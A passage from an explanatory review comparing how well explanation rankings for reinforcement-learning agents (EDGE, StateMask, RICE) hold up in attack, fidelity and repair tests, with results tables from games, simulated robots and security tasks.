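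The protocols differed. Cheng and colleagues overrode 10% of the steps rather than a fixed 30 steps, and they may have used a different agent. But even when they overrode 30% of the steps, the drop was only 11.68 points. In Pong, the two papers report similar drops of 65.47 and 63.04 points. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why the results differ much more in one game than in the other. A drop in win rate evidently depends on the whole experiment, so comparing drops across papers reveals little about the rankings.

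The 35-point drop is also less impressive because all five rankings that Guo and colleagues tested in You-Shall-Not-Pass lowered the win rate by between 29 and 35 points. EDGE's lead over the runner-up was 1.2 points, smaller than the standard deviation of either result. If five very different methods do about equally well, randomly chosen steps might too, but the main results include no random control.

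Attacks like these are not very independent of the fidelity score either, because both make the agent act randomly at highlighted steps. Guo and colleagues point out that the attack applies the ranking to new games, whereas the fidelity score uses the games that the ranking explains. The attack is therefore a better test of whether the ranking generalises, but StateMask still has the advantage of having been trained with random actions.

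### Using a ranking to repair an agent

Repair is less like how these methods learn. Guo and colleagues took games the agent had lost and replayed each one ten times, with random actions at five consecutive highlighted steps. If a replay led to a win, they stored those actions. The repaired agent uses a stored action whenever it reaches almost the same state, and otherwise follows its old policy. Cheng and colleagues instead restarted the game at the start of a highlighted stretch and continued training the agent from there. They also tried the stored-action method for comparison.

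The table shows how many percentage points each repair added to the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

| Ranking | Stored actions (Guo and colleagues) | Stored actions (Cheng and colleagues) | Further training (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | 2.91 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| State value $V$ | not tested | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| Lazy gap | not tested | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| StateMask | not tested | 0.25 | 2.42 |

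Ranking by $V$ helped three times as much as StateMask when the repair used stored actions, but less than half as much when it used further training. The best ranking for repair therefore depends on the repair method, just as the best ranking in a deletion test depends on the replacement action.

These gains are small. The largest repair gain is 2.91 points in EDGE's main results and 2.42 points in StateMask's. If an agent wins about half its games, the difference in win rate between two independent sets of 500 games has a standard error of about 3 points. The repeated experiments varied much less than this, perhaps because they reused the same starting positions, so the gains may be real, but they would still need to be confirmed on new positions.

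Repair can also make an agent worse. Guo and colleagues tested five rankings, and in Pong, stored actions based on three of them lowered the win rate, by up to 3.66 points. They attribute the drop to false positives, where the agent uses a stored action that doesn't suit the situation.

Cheng and colleagues achieved much larger gains with weaker agents, but the choice of ranking didn't always matter. In the board game Breakthrough, further training raised a half-trained agent's win rate by 65.8 to 69.0 points, whichever of the four rankings they used. An agent with so much to learn would probably have improved from almost any starting point. The ranking mattered more in Pong, where gains ranged from 5.4 to 13.6 points.

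Guo and colleagues' most convincing practical result comes from the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, where an opponent had learned to defeat the runner by deliberately falling over in ways that confused it. They hid the opponent from the runner at the steps each ranking identified as critical in lost games. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points with EDGE's ranking, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points with the other rankings. The differences are large, and EDGE had not learned its ranking by hiding anything from the runner. However, the main results don't show the effect of hiding the opponent at random steps or throughout the game.

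### A useful ranking can be unfaithful

A ranking can be faithful and still be useless for repairing the policy. The original robot depends on steps 4 and 8 but already takes a safe action at both, so extra training from those steps would achieve nothing. *RICE* acknowledges this problem and suggests filtering out critical states where the agent has already learned the best action.

An unfaithful ranking can also help with repair. The less reliable robot takes the stairwell one time in ten at step 4. A ranking that puts the harmless step 3 first would fail a deletion test. But if the robot restarts training at step 3, it reaches the stairwell one step later and gets as much practice there as if it had started at step 4.

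So an improvement after training can come from the extra training, a greater variety of starting points, or the ranking. *RICE* helps separate these causes. Its method starts some training episodes from a highlighted state and others from the normal beginning, and rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar states. *RICE* compares this method with ordinary further training, with the same method using randomly chosen states from the agent's runs, and with training that always starts from highlighted states. The table shows each alternative's improvement as a percentage of the full method's.

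| Task | Ordinary further training | Random states | Highlighted states only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Reacher (simulated robot) | 88% | 86% | 75% |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 95% | 94% | 53% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 26% | 33% | 8% |
| Network defence | 2% | −64% | −92% |
| Driving | 46% | 21% | −40% |
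| Evading malware detection | 47% | 42% | 52% |

With the simulated robots, random states produced 86% to 94% of the full method's improvement, so its success there provides little evidence about the ranking. In the other four tasks, random states produced at most 42% of the improvement, and in network defence they made the agent worse. Highlighted states beat random ones by about three standard deviations in driving but only about one in malware, so the evidence is stronger for driving. These results are good evidence that the highlighted states were better places to practise than random ones in at least some tasks.

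The last column shows that a repair test can easily mislead. Training only from highlighted states made the driving and network-defence agents worse than they were at the start, which *RICE* attributes to overfitting, meaning that the agent became too specialised in those states. The same ranking produced the largest improvement in both tasks when training also included normal starts. A developer who trained only from highlighted states would probably have rejected the ranking.

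*RICE* ranks states with a simplified StateMask, which trains the mask to earn as much reward as possible while randomising many steps. Cheng and colleagues had found that a similar design could hide a weak agent's mistakes. *RICE* avoids this problem by assuming that, in every state, random actions are on average no better than the agent's own. For an agent that needs repair, that assumption may fail in the very states where the agent makes mistakes. However, the simplified version had fidelity scores similar to StateMask's, and the two rankings led to almost equal improvements, so the difference may not have mattered in these tasks.

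In their later survey, Cheng and colleagues list fidelity and the effect on an agent's later performance as separate ways to evaluate explanations. They also describe a 2025 framework by Liu and Zhu that identifies an agent's mistakes and learns how best to use the explanations in retraining. The framework did better than earlier methods on simulated robots. An agent may already make its important decisions correctly, so looking for mistakes suits repair better than looking for important decisions. A list of mistakes could therefore be excellent for retraining and still omit most of the decisions on which the agent's success depends.
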